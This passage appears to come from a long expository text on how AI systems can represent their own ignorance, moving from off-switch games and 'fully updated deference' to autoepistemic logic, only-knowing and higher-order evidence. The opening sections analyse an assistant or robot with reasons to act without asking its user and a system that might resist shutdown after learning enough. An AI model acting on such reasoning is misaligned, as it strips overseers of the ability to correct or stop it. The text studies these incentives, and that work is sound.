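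The problem disappears if the robot treats her move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted the other shape would have placed the first block on top, because that move is unambiguous. So if she places it at the side, the robot concludes that she wants both blocks there, unless it gave that goal a prior probability of zero. The proof assumes that she chooses her moves almost perfectly with the robot's interpretation in mind, and that she loses nothing by signalling.

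### When each side knows something the other does not

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files from a user's computer. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these values:

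| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. She should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2, for an overall average of 1. The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. It therefore has a reason to act without asking the user, even though she is perfectly rational and they share the same goals.

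If the assistant could tell her the type of code, she could run it only in the two favourable cases, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can communicate everything it has observed loses nothing by always leaving the decision to a rational human. But in some of their examples, a partial improvement, such as giving the human more information or letting the assistant send a few more messages, makes the assistant defer less.

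Even when the assistant asks, the human must recognise what the question implies. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that detects a broken shelf bracket its operator cannot see. Fetching an item is worth 430 points if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not, and she puts the chance of a fault at 30%. She therefore values fetching it at 49 points on average, and would approve the request if she ignored what the robot's asking implied. The robot anticipates this and, because asking carries a 100-point penalty, fetches the item without asking and topples the stack. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop it. Otherwise, she may learn over time from accidents or repeated questions.

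### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot could learn this from other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself. In the numerical example, a robot that could find out the action's true value would score 7 points on average, compared with 5.85 if it waited for a human who errs one time in ten.

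The article *updated deference*, from about 2017, develops this into a general objection. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to the research group of Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch game. A system defers because the human knows something about its goal that it does not. This also gives it a reason to learn what she knows, and once it has learned all it can, it has no more reason to defer. If it foresees this, it may resist being switched off now so that it can pursue its goal better later.

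If the system learns correctly what people want, they lose little when it stops deferring to them. If its prior or model leads it to the wrong answer, it will behave like a system with a fixed wrong goal and will also resist attempts to correct how it learns. The article argues that nobody knew how to specify a starting point that would reliably lead to the right answer.

Uncertainty that no observation can remove gives the system no reason to defer to humans. If their behaviour reveals nothing about the right goal, the system will average over the remaining possibilities and act on the result, like the robot that acts at once for an expected 2.5 points.

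Other designs do not rely on uncertainty about the goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a proposal by Thornley for an agent with no preference about how long it runs. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent learns from rewards when to ask and when to act alone. Such an agent may accept correction without representing how its goal might be mistaken.

*Updated deference* suggests that a system might need "some nontrivially-structured recursive belief about one's own flawedness" to keep that representation. It would have to believe that its conclusions about what people want will be wrong even after it has accounted for all the evidence, including their attempt to switch it off. This is hard to combine with ordinary reasoning, because a system that has corrected for a known error normally expects its new conclusion to be better.

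## Working out what one does not know from what one does know

A system that stores its knowledge as a list of statements can look for gaps by searching the list, as the lookup program did when it printed "I don't know" after a failed search. But most useful stores also contain rules, and a statement can follow from the rules without appearing on the list. To establish that it does not know p, a system with rules must show that p does not follow from anything in its store.

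### When a failed search counts as a denial

Prolog and similar programming languages hold a store of facts and rules and answer a question by searching for a proof. They use a rule called negation as failure, by which a program concludes "not p" if its search for a proof of p ends without finding one. Suppose a program lists only the 9.10 and the 11.30 as Sunday trains. If a traveller asks whether the 7.40 runs on Sundays, the program answers no. It would give the same answer if the 7.40 did run but a typist had left it off the list, because the rule treats anything unproved as false.

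Negation as failure treats a statement as false when the system cannot prove it. In 1978, Keith Clark worked out what would justify this inference. The statement "a train runs on Sundays if it is the 9.10 or the 11.30" does not rule out other Sunday trains. With "if and only if" in place of "if", it follows logically that the 7.40 does not run on Sundays. Negation as failure therefore relies on an unstated premise that the list is complete, known as the closed-world assumption. This is reasonable for a railway's own timetable but dangerous for a patient's list of allergies, where a blank may mean that nobody asked.

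In 1987 Michael Gelfond showed that a logic program's "not p" can also be read as "p is not believed". Some later languages have both this negation and ordinary negation, which means "p is false". A programmer can then include the rule "if p is not believed, p is false" for timetables and leave it out for allergies. Without that rule, a failed search of the allergy list supports only the conclusion that the patient is not believed to have the allergy.

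Adding a fact to the store can also invalidate a conclusion drawn from a failed search. In an example from Brachman and Levesque (2005), the closed-world assumption allows a system to conclude "not q" from a store containing only p, but not from a store containing p and q. Such reasoning is non-monotonic, unlike ordinary logic, in which adding premises never removes a conclusion.

### Moore's older brother

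In the early 1980s the computer scientist Robert Moore asked why he believed he had no older brother, though nobody had told him so. He reasoned that if he had an older brother he would know about it, and he knew of none. Moore called this autoepistemic reasoning, or reasoning about one's own knowledge or belief.

Moore contrasted the argument that he has no older brother, because he would know if he did, with default reasoning such as "most MIT graduates are eldest sons, and I am an MIT graduate, so I am probably an eldest son". The default conclusion can be false even if both premises are true, whereas the argument about the brother can fail only if he is wrong to assume that he would know. A man whose parents gave up a son for adoption before having him may make this mistake, and searching his beliefs will not reveal it.

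Default reasoning and autoepistemic reasoning are harder to separate in practice. The best-known formal system for defaults is Raymond Reiter's default logic. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński argue in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning* that Reiter translated each default into a different, autoepistemic proposition and formalised that instead. "Birds fly", for example, becomes something like "a bird flies unless I believe that it does not".

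Moore built his logic on belief because a system cannot always tell by reflection that it does not *know* something. If it falsely believes p, it will think that it knows p. But if it does not *believe* p, it can tell that it doesn't, and since knowledge requires belief, it can conclude that it does not know p.

### Stable expansions

Moore's logic describes the beliefs of an ideal reasoner that starts from a set of premises A and can reflect on its own beliefs. As *Know your exceptions* (2024) sets out, a set of beliefs T is stable if it meets three conditions:

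1. T contains everything that follows logically from its members.
2. If p is in T, then so is Bp ("I believe p").
3. If p is not in T, then ¬Bp ("I do not believe p") is in T.

The third condition is negative introspection applied to belief. According to *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010), Moore's system matches the non-monotonic version of KD45, the usual logic of belief.

A stable set can still contain beliefs that have nothing to do with the premises. A stable expansion of A rules these out. It is a set T that contains exactly what follows from A together with correct reports of what T does and does not contain:

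T = { q : A ∪ {Bp : p ∈ T} ∪ {¬Bp : p ∉ T} ⊨ q }

The symbol ⊨ means that q follows from the statements on its left. Because T appears on both sides, a reasoner cannot simply build it up one conclusion at a time. It might have to withdraw an inference from the absence of p if it derived p later. Instead, it proposes a candidate for T and checks whether the right-hand side produces the same set.

For example, let b mean "I have an older brother" and e mean "I am the eldest son", and take these two premises:

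b → Bb
¬b → e

Suppose that b is not in T. Then ¬Bb is available, and together with the first premise it implies ¬b. The second premise then gives e. Nothing implies b, so the candidate passes the check. Suppose instead that b is in T. Then Bb is available, but the first premise is only that b implies Bb, not the converse, so b does not follow and the candidate fails. The theory therefore has one stable expansion, in which the reasoner believes that he has no older brother and is the eldest son.

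If his parents then tell him about an older brother, b becomes a third premise. Now b and Bb are both in T, and ¬b and e no longer follow, although both original premises still stand. Moore explained this by comparing "I believe" with words such as "I" and "now", whose reference depends on who uses them and when. Bb describes the reasoner's current beliefs, which the new fact has changed.

### Premises with no stable expansion, or with several

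Some premises permit no stable expansion. One example is ¬Bp → p, or "if I do not believe p, then p is true". If p is not in T, then ¬Bp is in T, and p follows, so p should have been in T. If p is in T, the premise no longer supports it. A reasoner with only this premise has no settled state of belief it can justify.

Other premises permit several expansions. Suppose a caretaker's only information about a key is "if I do not believe that Ann has it, Ben has it" and "if I do not believe that Ben has it, Ann has it". In one expansion, he believes that Ann has the key and has no reason to think that Ben does. In the other, the names are reversed. An observer who knew only his premises could be sure only of the beliefs that both expansions share, such as that Ann or Ben has the key. But the caretaker cannot hold only the shared beliefs, because he would then not believe that Ann has the key,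 and on noticing this he would conclude that Ben has it.

Having several expansions can be useful. *Fixpoint 3-valued semantics for autoepistemic logic* describes how a programmer can encode a problem so that each expansion corresponds to one solution. This helps when any solution will do, but not when a system needs to report what it believes.

The premise Bp → p, "if I believe p, then p is true", causes a different problem: the reasoner can believe p with no support except that belief itself. The premise has one expansion without p, where ¬Bp holds and nothing implies p, and another with p, where Bp holds and the premise yields p. Moore's definition allows the second expansion because it lets Bp serve as a starting point for deriving p.

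The problem grows if a system assumes that all its beliefs are true, and so adopts Bp → p for every p. Any belief can then support itself, and Moore remarked that such an agent "is liable to believe anything". Later researchers, including Kurt Konolige in 1988, proposed stricter definitions. Under one kind, the reasoner may start from statements about what it does not believe, but may add Bp only after deriving p by other means. This rules out self-supporting beliefs but keeps the argument about the older brother, which uses only ¬Bb.

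### Only knowing

Whether a system can correctly report "I do not know q" depends on everything in its store, but the ordinary knowledge operator K cannot express that certain statements are all the system knows. Aucher and Belle (2015) point out in *Multi-Agent Only Knowing on Planet Kripke* that Kp leaves open whether the system also knows p ∧ q. To derive ignorance from statements with K alone, one would also have to list everything the system does not know.

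Hector Levesque introduced an operator O for "all I know is". Kp ("I know p") requires p to be true in every state that the system's information leaves open. Op also requires p to be false in all other states, so the open states are exactly those where p is true. If q has no logical connection with p, q is true in some of these states and false in others, so Op implies that the system does not know whether q. *Multi-Agent Only-Knowing* (Lakemeyer, 2013) gives the example "all I know is that the father of George is a teacher". It follows that I know that someone is a teacher but not who. If the statement began with "I know" instead of "all I know is", it would leave open whether I know who the teacher is.

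In *All I Know*, Levesque aimed to capture reasoning from what one knows to what one does not know, using only the classical notions of logic. The step from "all I know is p" to "I do not know q" is ordinary deduction. It remains valid after one learns q, but its premise becomes false, and "all I know is p and q" replaces that premise.

Levesque also used the operator to characterize Moore's stable expansions. *Multi-Agent Only-Knowing Revisited* (2010) recounts his proof that the stable expansions of a statement are exactly the sets of beliefs a system can have when that statement is all it knows. The caretaker can therefore have either of two sets of beliefs when his premises are all he knows, and ¬Bp → p can never be all that a system knows.

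### Which statements can be all that a system knows

Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses had approached the question differently in 1984. They looked for the state in which the system accepts a statement and knows as little else as possible. This state leaves open every possible world that any other state accepting the statement leaves open. If such a state exists, they call the statement "honest", and the state determines what the system does not know.

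"Ann or Ben has the key" is honest. The least state rules out only the possibility that neither has it, so the system does not know which of them does. "I know that Ann has the key or I know that Ben has it" is not honest, because a system that can inspect its own knowledge would know which half was true, and so would know more than the statement contains. Two states fit the statement, one in which the system knows that Ann has the key and one in which it knows that Ben does, and neither contains less knowledge than the other.

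Halpern (1993) showed in *Reasoning About Only Knowing with Many Agents* that, for a single agent, the notion of only knowing is the same in the logic of knowledge as in the logic of belief. The Halpern–Moses test therefore applies directly to the premises that caused trouble for Moore, as well as to the brother example.

| Premises | Stable expansions | Is there a least state? |
|---|---|---|
| b → Bb | One, with ¬b | No: believing b and believing ¬b both fit |
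| ¬Bp → p | None | Yes: believing p |
| Bp → p | Two, with and without p | Yes: not believing p |
| ¬Bp → q and ¬Bq → p | Two, one with p and one with q | No: believing p and believing q both fit |

Choosing the least state removes the self-supporting belief, but it also blocks the argument about the older brother, because the only test is whether a state of belief is compatible with the premises, and a groundless belief in an older brother is compatible with them. Moore's definition excludes that belief because nothing supports it. For a system that has to draw conclusions from gaps in its knowledge, the stricter versions of Moore's definition seem the better choice, since they allow the argument about the brother while still excluding the self-supporting belief.

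The meaning of "least" is also open to dispute. *Honesty in partial logic* (van der Hoek, Jaspars and Thijsse, 1995) compares three ways of ordering states of knowledge in a weaker logic and shows that the choice of ordering affects which statements are honest.

### What it costs to compute one's own ignorance

A stable expansion is infinite, since it contains p, Bp, BBp and so on. According to *The Complexity of Reasoning for Fragments of Autoepistemic Logic* (2010), Ilkka Niemelä found a finite core that is enough to describe each expansion in propositional logic, which has no words like "every" or "some". In outline, a program can mark each statement of the form Bp in the premises as true or false, then use ordinary logic to check that p follows whenever Bp is marked true and does not follow whenever Bp is marked false.

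The brother theory contains only one belief statement, Bb, so there are two cases to check. With 30 such statements, there are 2³⁰ cases, more than a billion. Checking just one requires deciding what follows in propositional logic, which is itself a hard problem. Problems that combine a hard search with a hard check in this way are placed at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a ranking of problems by difficulty. Rosati proved that reasoning about only knowing is also at this level, so it is as hard as autoepistemic logic. No known method solves all such problems in a time that grows only as a fixed power of their size.

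First-order logic adds "every", "some" and relations between things, and with these the difficulty is no longer only one of time. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every first-order store and every p, whether p follows from the store. A program can list the consequences one after another, so if p follows, it will eventually appear. If p does not follow, the search may run for ever. The system can thus confirm what it knows by waiting long enough, but in general no amount of waiting confirms that it does not know something. (This limit applies to stores about any subject, and is separate from the limits on what a system can prove about itself.)

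The same obstacle appears in Levesque's axioms. One of them applies only to logically consistent statements, and *Multi-Agent Only Knowing* (Halpern and Lakemeyer, 2001) notes that a program can check consistency in propositional logic but not in first-order logic. The paper adds that the first-order version of Levesque's proof system is incomplete, so it misses some valid conclusions.

Rosati proved that if a program can decide what follows in some part of first-order logic, adding "all I know" keeps the problem decidable, provided the language forbids quantifying-in. Quantifying-in means using "someone" outside the knowledge operator to pick out a person inside it, as in "there is someone whom I know to be a teacher". The restriction also rules out "I know that someone is a teacher, but not who", because "not who" is the denial of that sentence.

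### Reasoning without a complete survey

All these methods assume that the system can survey everything it has stored and everything that follows from it. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) restates this assumption, called logical omniscience, as the claim that an agent that is not ignorant of a statement is not ignorant of any of its consequences. According to the paper, a model should instead have the agent derive no more than its time, memory and attention allow, but still everything one could reasonably expect of it.

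One way to drop the assumption is to define explicit knowledge as what the system's own procedure can compute. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* calls such a procedure sound if its definite answers are correct. A sound procedure may still fail to answer a question that the system's information settles, so a failure to answer does not prove that the information is missing. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015) likewise argue in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* that what an agent knows depends both on the statements it stores and on how much reasoning one expects of it.

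An older approach, step-logic, treats reasoning as something that takes time. At each step, the system can always search its conclusions so far, because the list is finite, and record that p is not among them. *Reasoning Situated in Time I* uses a step-logic program to solve Moore's brother problem. The program can also detect a contradiction among its conclusions and act to correct it, whereas in ordinary logic a single contradiction implies every statement.

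Such a system replaces the premise "p does not follow from anything I know" with "I have not derived p so far", and the other premise has to change to match. The man without an older brother now needs to believe that if he had one, the fact would come to mind almost at once. This is plausible for brothers but not for the clerk's sixty-station tour, because she could conclude very little from searching for ten minutes without finding a route.

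## Why a system that can be wrong cannot see all its errors

Moore built his logic on belief because a system with a false belief takes it for knowledge. In 1978 the logician Wolfgang Lenzen had found a problem with S5, the logic of knowledge with both introspection principles. Combined with a few plausible principles about belief, S5 implies that a system never has a false belief.

### How belief collapses into knowledge

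In *Should Knowledge Entail Belief?*, Halpern (1996) presents Lenzen's argument as one about certainty, the strongest kind of belief. The argument assumes four things about the system. It has negative introspection, so whenever it does not know something, it knows that it does not. Its beliefs are consistent. It believes whatever it knows. It also takes each of its beliefs to be knowledge, because a person who is certain of something thinks she knows it.

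Let p be the claim that the 7.40 runs on Sundays. Suppose the railway clerk with the out-of-date timetable is certain of p but does not know p.

1. She takes her beliefs to be knowledge, so she is certain that she knows p: BKp.
2. She does not know p, so by negative introspection she knows that she does not: K¬Kp.
3. She believes whatever she knows, so she is certain that she does not know p: B¬Kp.
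4. She is now certain both that she knows p and that she does not, which contradicts the consistency of her beliefs.

The same contradiction follows for any p that she believes but does not know. She must therefore know everything she believes, and since nobody can know a falsehood, she can never be wrong.

Aucher (2014), in *Principles of Knowledge, Belief and Conditional Belief*, reports a proof by Wiebe van der Hoek that giving up any one of the four premises blocks the collapse. Logic alone therefore does not settle which one to give up, and authors have made different choices.

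| Premise | In symbols | Who gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Negative introspection | ¬Kp → K¬Kp | Lenzen; Lamarre and Shoham |
| Consistency | ¬(Bp ∧ B¬p) | none of these authors |
| The system believes whatever it knows | Kp → Bp | Voorbraak; Halpern restricts it |
| The system takes its beliefs to be knowledge | Bp → BKp | Kraus and Lehmann; Moses and Shoham; Friedman and Halpern |

Giving up the last premise allows only some kinds of false belief. The other three still imply that a system that is certain it knows p does know p. If it did not know p, it would know that it did not, and so could not consistently be certain that it did. This result suits a program that keeps track of its assumptions, because such a program can believe p without thinking that it knows p. Moses and Shoham interpret "the program believes p" as "the program knows that p follows from a certain assumption". The result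 does not fit the clerk, who is certain that she knows the train runs.

Voorbraak gives up the principle that knowledge implies belief. His notion of knowledge applies to any device that processes information, even a thermostat, and does not require the device to be aware of what it believes. Halpern keeps the principle for statements about the world and drops it for some statements about the system's own knowledge. He points out that the usual arguments for the principle cover only statements about the world, and that it is unclear what would justify a belief such as "I do not know p".

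The water-tank program illustrates Halpern's version. Its gauge reads "full", which could mean that the tank is full or that the gauge has stuck and the tank is half empty, but the program gives the stuck gauge a probability of zero. In Halpern's model, the program knows what is true in both states and believes what is true in the first. If the gauge has stuck, the program falsely believes that the tank is full. Its information implies that it does not know this, so by the model's definition it knows that it does not know. It still believes that it knows, because its beliefs about its own knowledge also leave out the stuck gauge. The logic is consistent, but "knows" here describes only what the program's information implies, so the program could not use this knowledge to correct itself.

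Halpern thinks the right choice depends on the application, and for practical reasons he is most sympathetic to giving up the premise that a system takes its beliefs to be knowledge. Aucher finds Halpern's restriction somewhat ad hoc and thinks it most reasonable to give up negative introspection. He describes a professor who is certain that a colleague's seminar is on Thursday when it is really on Tuesday. She does not know that it is on Thursday, but it would be odd to say she knows that she does not know this.

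A system can also escape the argument by being certain of less. Lenzen distinguished certainty from weak belief, which is thinking something more likely than not. Someone who thinks rain is likely does not usually think she knows it will rain, so the premise that she takes her beliefs to be knowledge fails. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, she can weakly believe of each ticket that it will lose, while being certain that one will win. She knows that exactly one of her 100 beliefs is false, but not which one.

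### A model with two states

The earlier model of knowledge guaranteed negative introspection because it divided states into cells. Negative introspection can fail in a model with only two states. In state a, the tank is full and the gauge works, so it shows "full". In state b, the tank is half empty but the gauge is stuck at "full". Suppose that in state a the program can rule out b, because a working gauge gives it knowledge, but that in state b it can rule out neither state.

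| Actual state | States the program cannot rule out | Knows that a obtains? | Knows that it does not know this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | yes | no |
| b | a, b | no | no |

At b, both a and b are open, so the program does not know that a obtains. To know that it lacks this knowledge, it would have to lack it in every open state, but it has the knowledge at a. *Knowing that you do not know everything* (2026) writes negative introspection for events as ¬KE ⊆ K¬KE. Here E is the event {a}, ¬KE is {b}, and K¬KE is empty, so negative introspection fails. At b, the program is therefore ignorant of its own ignorance. Positive introspection still holds, so Fine's proof applies, and the program cannot know that it is in this position.

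The program can rule out b in only one of the two states, and one might object that it should not be able to do so in either, since the gauge reads "full" in both. The textbook *Logic 2* defends this kind of asymmetry with a more familiar case. If we know that we have hands, we can rule out being handless brains in a vat with false experiences of hands, but a brain in a vat cannot rule out having hands, because it knows very little about the world. If we instead treat the two cases as alike, we put both states in one cell and recover negative introspection. We then have to say that nobody knows that she has hands and that even a working gauge never gives the program knowledge.

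### Does a system that knows also know that it knows?

Hintikka rejected negative introspection but accepted positive introspection, and noted that Plato, Aristotle and Spinoza had accepted it too. He defended positive introspection for a strong sense of knowledge, in which someone who knows p has grounds so good that no further information would make her give up p. If she still wondered whether her grounds were good enough, she would not yet know p in this sense.

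According to Aucher, internalists tend to favor the principle. They hold that whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer. Externalists, who tend to reject the principle, allow justification to depend on facts the believer cannot check. On an externalist view, a reliable gauge can give the program knowledge even if the program has no evidence that the gauge is reliable. The program could then know that the tank is full without knowing that it knows.

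The philosopher Timothy Williamson gave a different argument against positive introspection in 2000. His character Mr Magoo estimates the height of a tree by eye. Suppose the tree is 600 inches tall. Magoo can see that it is not 10 inches tall, but he cannot judge its height to the nearest inch. If it were 11 inches tall, he could not tell that it was not 10. In general, if Magoo knows that the tree is not i inches tall, then it is not i + 1 inches tall. Williamson calls this a margin for error principle. Magoo is aware of the limits of his eyesight, so he knows the principle holds for every i.

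1. Magoo knows that the tree is not 10 inches tall.
2. By positive introspection, he knows that he knows this.
3. By the margin principle, he knows that if he knows that the tree is not 10 inches tall, then it is not 11 inches tall.
4. By distribution, he knows that the tree is not 11 inches tall.

After 590 rounds of the same reasoning, he knows that the tree is not 600 inches tall. But the tree is 600 inches tall, and nobody can know a falsehood. Williamson concludes that the mistake is to assume positive introspection.

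A person might know something without knowing that he knows it. Suppose that Magoo, judging by eye, cannot rule out any height within 24 inches of the true one. When he looks at the 600-inch tree, he knows that it is at most 640 inches tall, because the greatest height he cannot rule out is 624. But if the tree were 624 inches tall, he could not rule out heights up to 648, so he would not know that it was at most 640. Since he cannot rule out 624, he does not know that he knows the tree is at most 640 inches tall. He does know that he knows it is at most 650 inches tall, but a third level of knowledge would require a limit of at least 672, and each further level raises that minimum by another 24 inches.

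Several replies accept that Magoo's eyesight is inexact but deny that the margin principle covers everything he knows. Dokic and Égré (2009), in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, argue that Williamson does not distinguish perceptual knowledge from knowledge gained by other means, such as reflection. Magoo sees that the tree is not 10 inches tall, but he infers that it is not 11. A principle about what he can see does not apply to that inference, so the second round never starts. Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, argues that a margin principle describes what someone learns from one inexact observation, not everything she knows. If Magoo looked up the tree's exact height in a reliable register, he would know that it was not 599 inches tall, whatever the limits of his eyesight.

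Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, questions the margin principle. Its usual justification is that Magoo's judgement would be unreliable if he could easily have made the same judgement about a slightly different tree and been wrong. That reasoning does not apply when the quantity could not easily have been different. If a machine cuts every fence post to the same length, someone may judge that length inexactly by eye, but they could not easily have been judging a slightly longer post. Ramachandran (2012), in *The KK-principle, margins for error, and safety*, rejects three arguments that positive introspection fails even in the most favourable circumstances, and concludes that it should hold in them.

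These replies weaken the argument from the tree, and positive introspection is still easier to defend than negative introspection. But a principle that holds in favourable circumstances is of limited use to a system that does not know whether its circumstances are favourable.

### The pilot who may be short of oxygen

A system that cannot identify its errors may still get evidence that it is likely to make them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022) distinguishes first-order evidence, which bears directly on the question a believer is trying to answer, from higher-order evidence, which is about her rational capacities, performance or evidential situation.

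The standard example concerns hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs judgement while the person feels well. In the version in Christensen's *Rational Reflection* (2010), a pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach an airstrip 50 miles beyond her original destination. She then notices that her altimeter reads 10,825 feet, and she knows that hypoxia becomes a concern at about 10,000 feet. The reading gives her a reason to doubt her calculation, although it is not evidence about the fuel itself. Christensen argues that she should become less confident even if the altimeter is faulty and her calculation was correct, because she has no way of knowing this.

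One way to work out how far her confidence should fall is to treat her reasoning like any other instrument. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* considers this approach for a pilot who begins with a 50% probability of having enough fuel. She reads her dials and becomes confident that she does, but ground control then tells her that she has hypoxia and that pilots in this condition interpret such readings no better than chance. If her reasoning gives the right answer with probability r, whichever answer that is, and p is her probability before she reasoned, her new probability should be

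p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r))

With r = 0.95, this gives 95%. With r = 0.5, it gives the starting probability p, so she returns to 50%, and a pilot who had started at 80% would return to 80%. If there is an even chance that she has hypoxia, r is 0.725, halfway between 0.5 and 0.95, and she should be 72.5% sure.

The instrument approach works well for a faulty gauge or poor colour vision, but for reasoning it conflicts with the usual way of updating probabilities. Before take-off, the pilot could have asked how likely she was to have enough fuel if the dials gave these readings. The right answer would have been 95%, even if she had known she would later have hypoxia, because the state of her brain does not affect the fuel. Under the usual rule, she should adopt that 95% once she sees the readings, whatever ground control says. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* argues that the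 instrument approach cannot remove this conflict as long as the pilot is uncertain about what it is rational to believe, and suggests describing her uncertainty in some other way.

Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, proposes that someone who considers her present state of mind worse than an earlier one should defer to her earlier probabilities. For the pilot, that could mean returning to the 50% she held before reading the dials. But her earlier self would also have put the probability of having enough fuel at 95%, given these readings. The pilot cannot look up that earlier opinion, so she would have to work it out again with a brain that may be short of oxygen.

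### Rational reflection

Christensen looks for a general principle linking what a person believes to what she believes it is rational to believe. Doubting her own probabilities need not give her a reason to change them. Someone who gives a Democrat a 70% chance of winning the next presidential election may doubt that exactly 70% is right, but if her estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, she has no reason to change it. A Republican who gives the same estimate, then learns that he always exaggerates the chance of unpleasant outcomes, does have a reason to lower it.

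The principle he considers is called rational reflection. Write Cr for a person's actual probabilities and Pr for the probabilities that would be most rational in her situation. Then

Cr(A | Pr(A) = n) = n

When a reasoner supposes that the rational probability of A is n, she should give A the probability n under that supposition. If she is unsure what n is, her probability for A should be the average of the values she considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. For example, if she thinks 60% and 90% are equally likely to be the rational probability, she should give A a probability of 75%.

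Christensen then shows that the principle fails in a case adapted from Williamson. Chloe glances at a clock that has a minute hand but no markings. The hand is at 21 minutes, and the most rational response is to give that position a probability of 30%, its neighbours 20% each, and 19 and 23 minutes 10% each. Suppose that the remaining 10% is split between 18 and 24, and that the same pattern, centred on the true position, is rational wherever the hand is. Chloe knows all this. She therefore knows that 30% is the rational probability for 21 minutes only if the hand is really there, and that otherwise a lower one is rational. The average she should adopt is

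0.3 × 0.3 + 2 × (0.2 × 0.2) + 2 × (0.1 × 0.1) + 2 × (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.195

If she reflects rationally, she should therefore lower her probability from 30% to 19.5%, even though we assumed that 30% was the rational response to what she saw.

The philosopher Adam Elga traced the problem to a conflict between rational reflection and the possibility of being rationally unsure what is rational. Suppose P is a person's set of probabilities and P′ is a set that she thinks might be ideal. Rational reflection requires P(H | P′ is ideal) = P′(H) for every statement H. Now let H be the statement "P′ is ideal". The left side is then 1, so P′ must also give this statement a probability of 1. The same holds for every set that she thinks might be ideal, so rational reflection rules out being rationally unsure what is rational.

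Elga's amended principle, new rational reflection, is

P(H | P′ is ideal) = P′(H | P′ is ideal)

He compares the candidate sets of probabilities to a panel of experts. The best expert may not be sure that she is the best. Someone who supposes that she is has information that the expert lacks, and should ask what the expert would think if she had it too. In Chloe's case, if she supposes that the ideal probabilities are those for a hand at 21 minutes, she is in effect supposing that the hand is at 21, so the amended principle gives that position a probability of 1. If she supposes that any other set is ideal, the principle gives it 0. The weighted average is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0, or 30%, so Chloe can keep her original probability.

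*Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* disputes whether the clock refutes the original principle. It argues that an ideal reasoner can make random errors but not systematic ones, and that Christensen and Elga overlook this distinction. Chloe's 30% can be too high but never too low, which does look more like bias than random error.

Elga's principle alone does not tell the pilot what to do. After hearing from ground control, she may be quite sure that 50% is the rational probability given everything she has been told, but still unsure what the dial readings alone support. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* therefore modifies the principle to apply to the dial readings. It proves that, under the modified principle, her probability of having enough fuel should return to 50% if and only if her probability that the readings support this conclusion also returns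 to 50%.

### Should a warning always lower confidence?

Christensen argues that the pilot should lower her confidence. If she could rationally remain almost certain that she had enough fuel, she could rationally fly on to the distant airstrip, but flying on would be reckless. He also imagines a gambler who gives a horse a 40% chance of finishing in the money, until a trustworthy oracle tells him that his evidence makes 70% the rational figure. It would be strange for him to believe the oracle and stay at 40%.

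Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, doubts that evidence of a possible flaw in one's reasoning always removes the justification for a belief. Suppose that a mountaineer checks her rope and anchor, correctly concludes by following the right rules of reasoning that the rope is secure, and then learns that she may have hypoxia, which can impair reasoning. If this warning makes her belief unjustified, following correct rules is not enough, and she must also lack evidence that she has failed to follow them. The rules can then conflict, because one requires her to trust her checks and another requires her to suspend judgement.

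Lasonen-Aarnio considers three ways to handle conflicting rules: combining them into one master rule, ranking them so that one overrides another, and accepting that some conflicts have no solution. She finds problems with all three. Part of the difficulty is that a warning can apply to any rule, including the rule for responding to warnings. Suppose someone learns that she has taken a drug that makes people update their beliefs incorrectly. She should presumably update on this news, but the news also gives her a reason to distrust that update. Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a belief can be rational even when the believer has what looks like strong evidence that it is not.

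Defenders of lowering confidence have answered her. Skipper argues in *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas* that warnings can defeat rational beliefs without creating such conflicts. Conee replies in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment* that her main argument does not apply to every theory of this kind, and that another of her arguments relies on an assumption she cannot justify.

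Some of the disagreement seems to come from using "rational" in different senses. Suppose that 100 pilots receive the warning, that half of them have hypoxia and reason no better than chance, and that the other half are right 95% of the time. If they all remain 95% sure of their conclusions, only about 72 or 73 will be right, so the group is badly overconfident. A pilot without hypoxia would do better to ignore the warning, but she cannot tell that she is unaffected, because the pilots with hypoxia also feel well. Christensen's verdict is the better guide for designing a system that must act on such warnings. Lasonen-Aarnio could still be right that a healthy pilot's evidence supports her original conclusion.

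*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) applies the debate to an AI agent that examines source code to find out whether an attacker could exploit a function. After the agent reaches a conclusion, an evaluator warns it that its reasoning was unsound. On what the paper calls defeat views, a misleading warning removes the justification that the code provided, so the agent should give up its conclusion. On level-splitting views, the code can still justify the conclusion while the warning justifies the agent in thinking that the conclusion is unjustified. Epistemic akrasia, which means holding a belief while judging it unjustified, can therefore be rational on these views.

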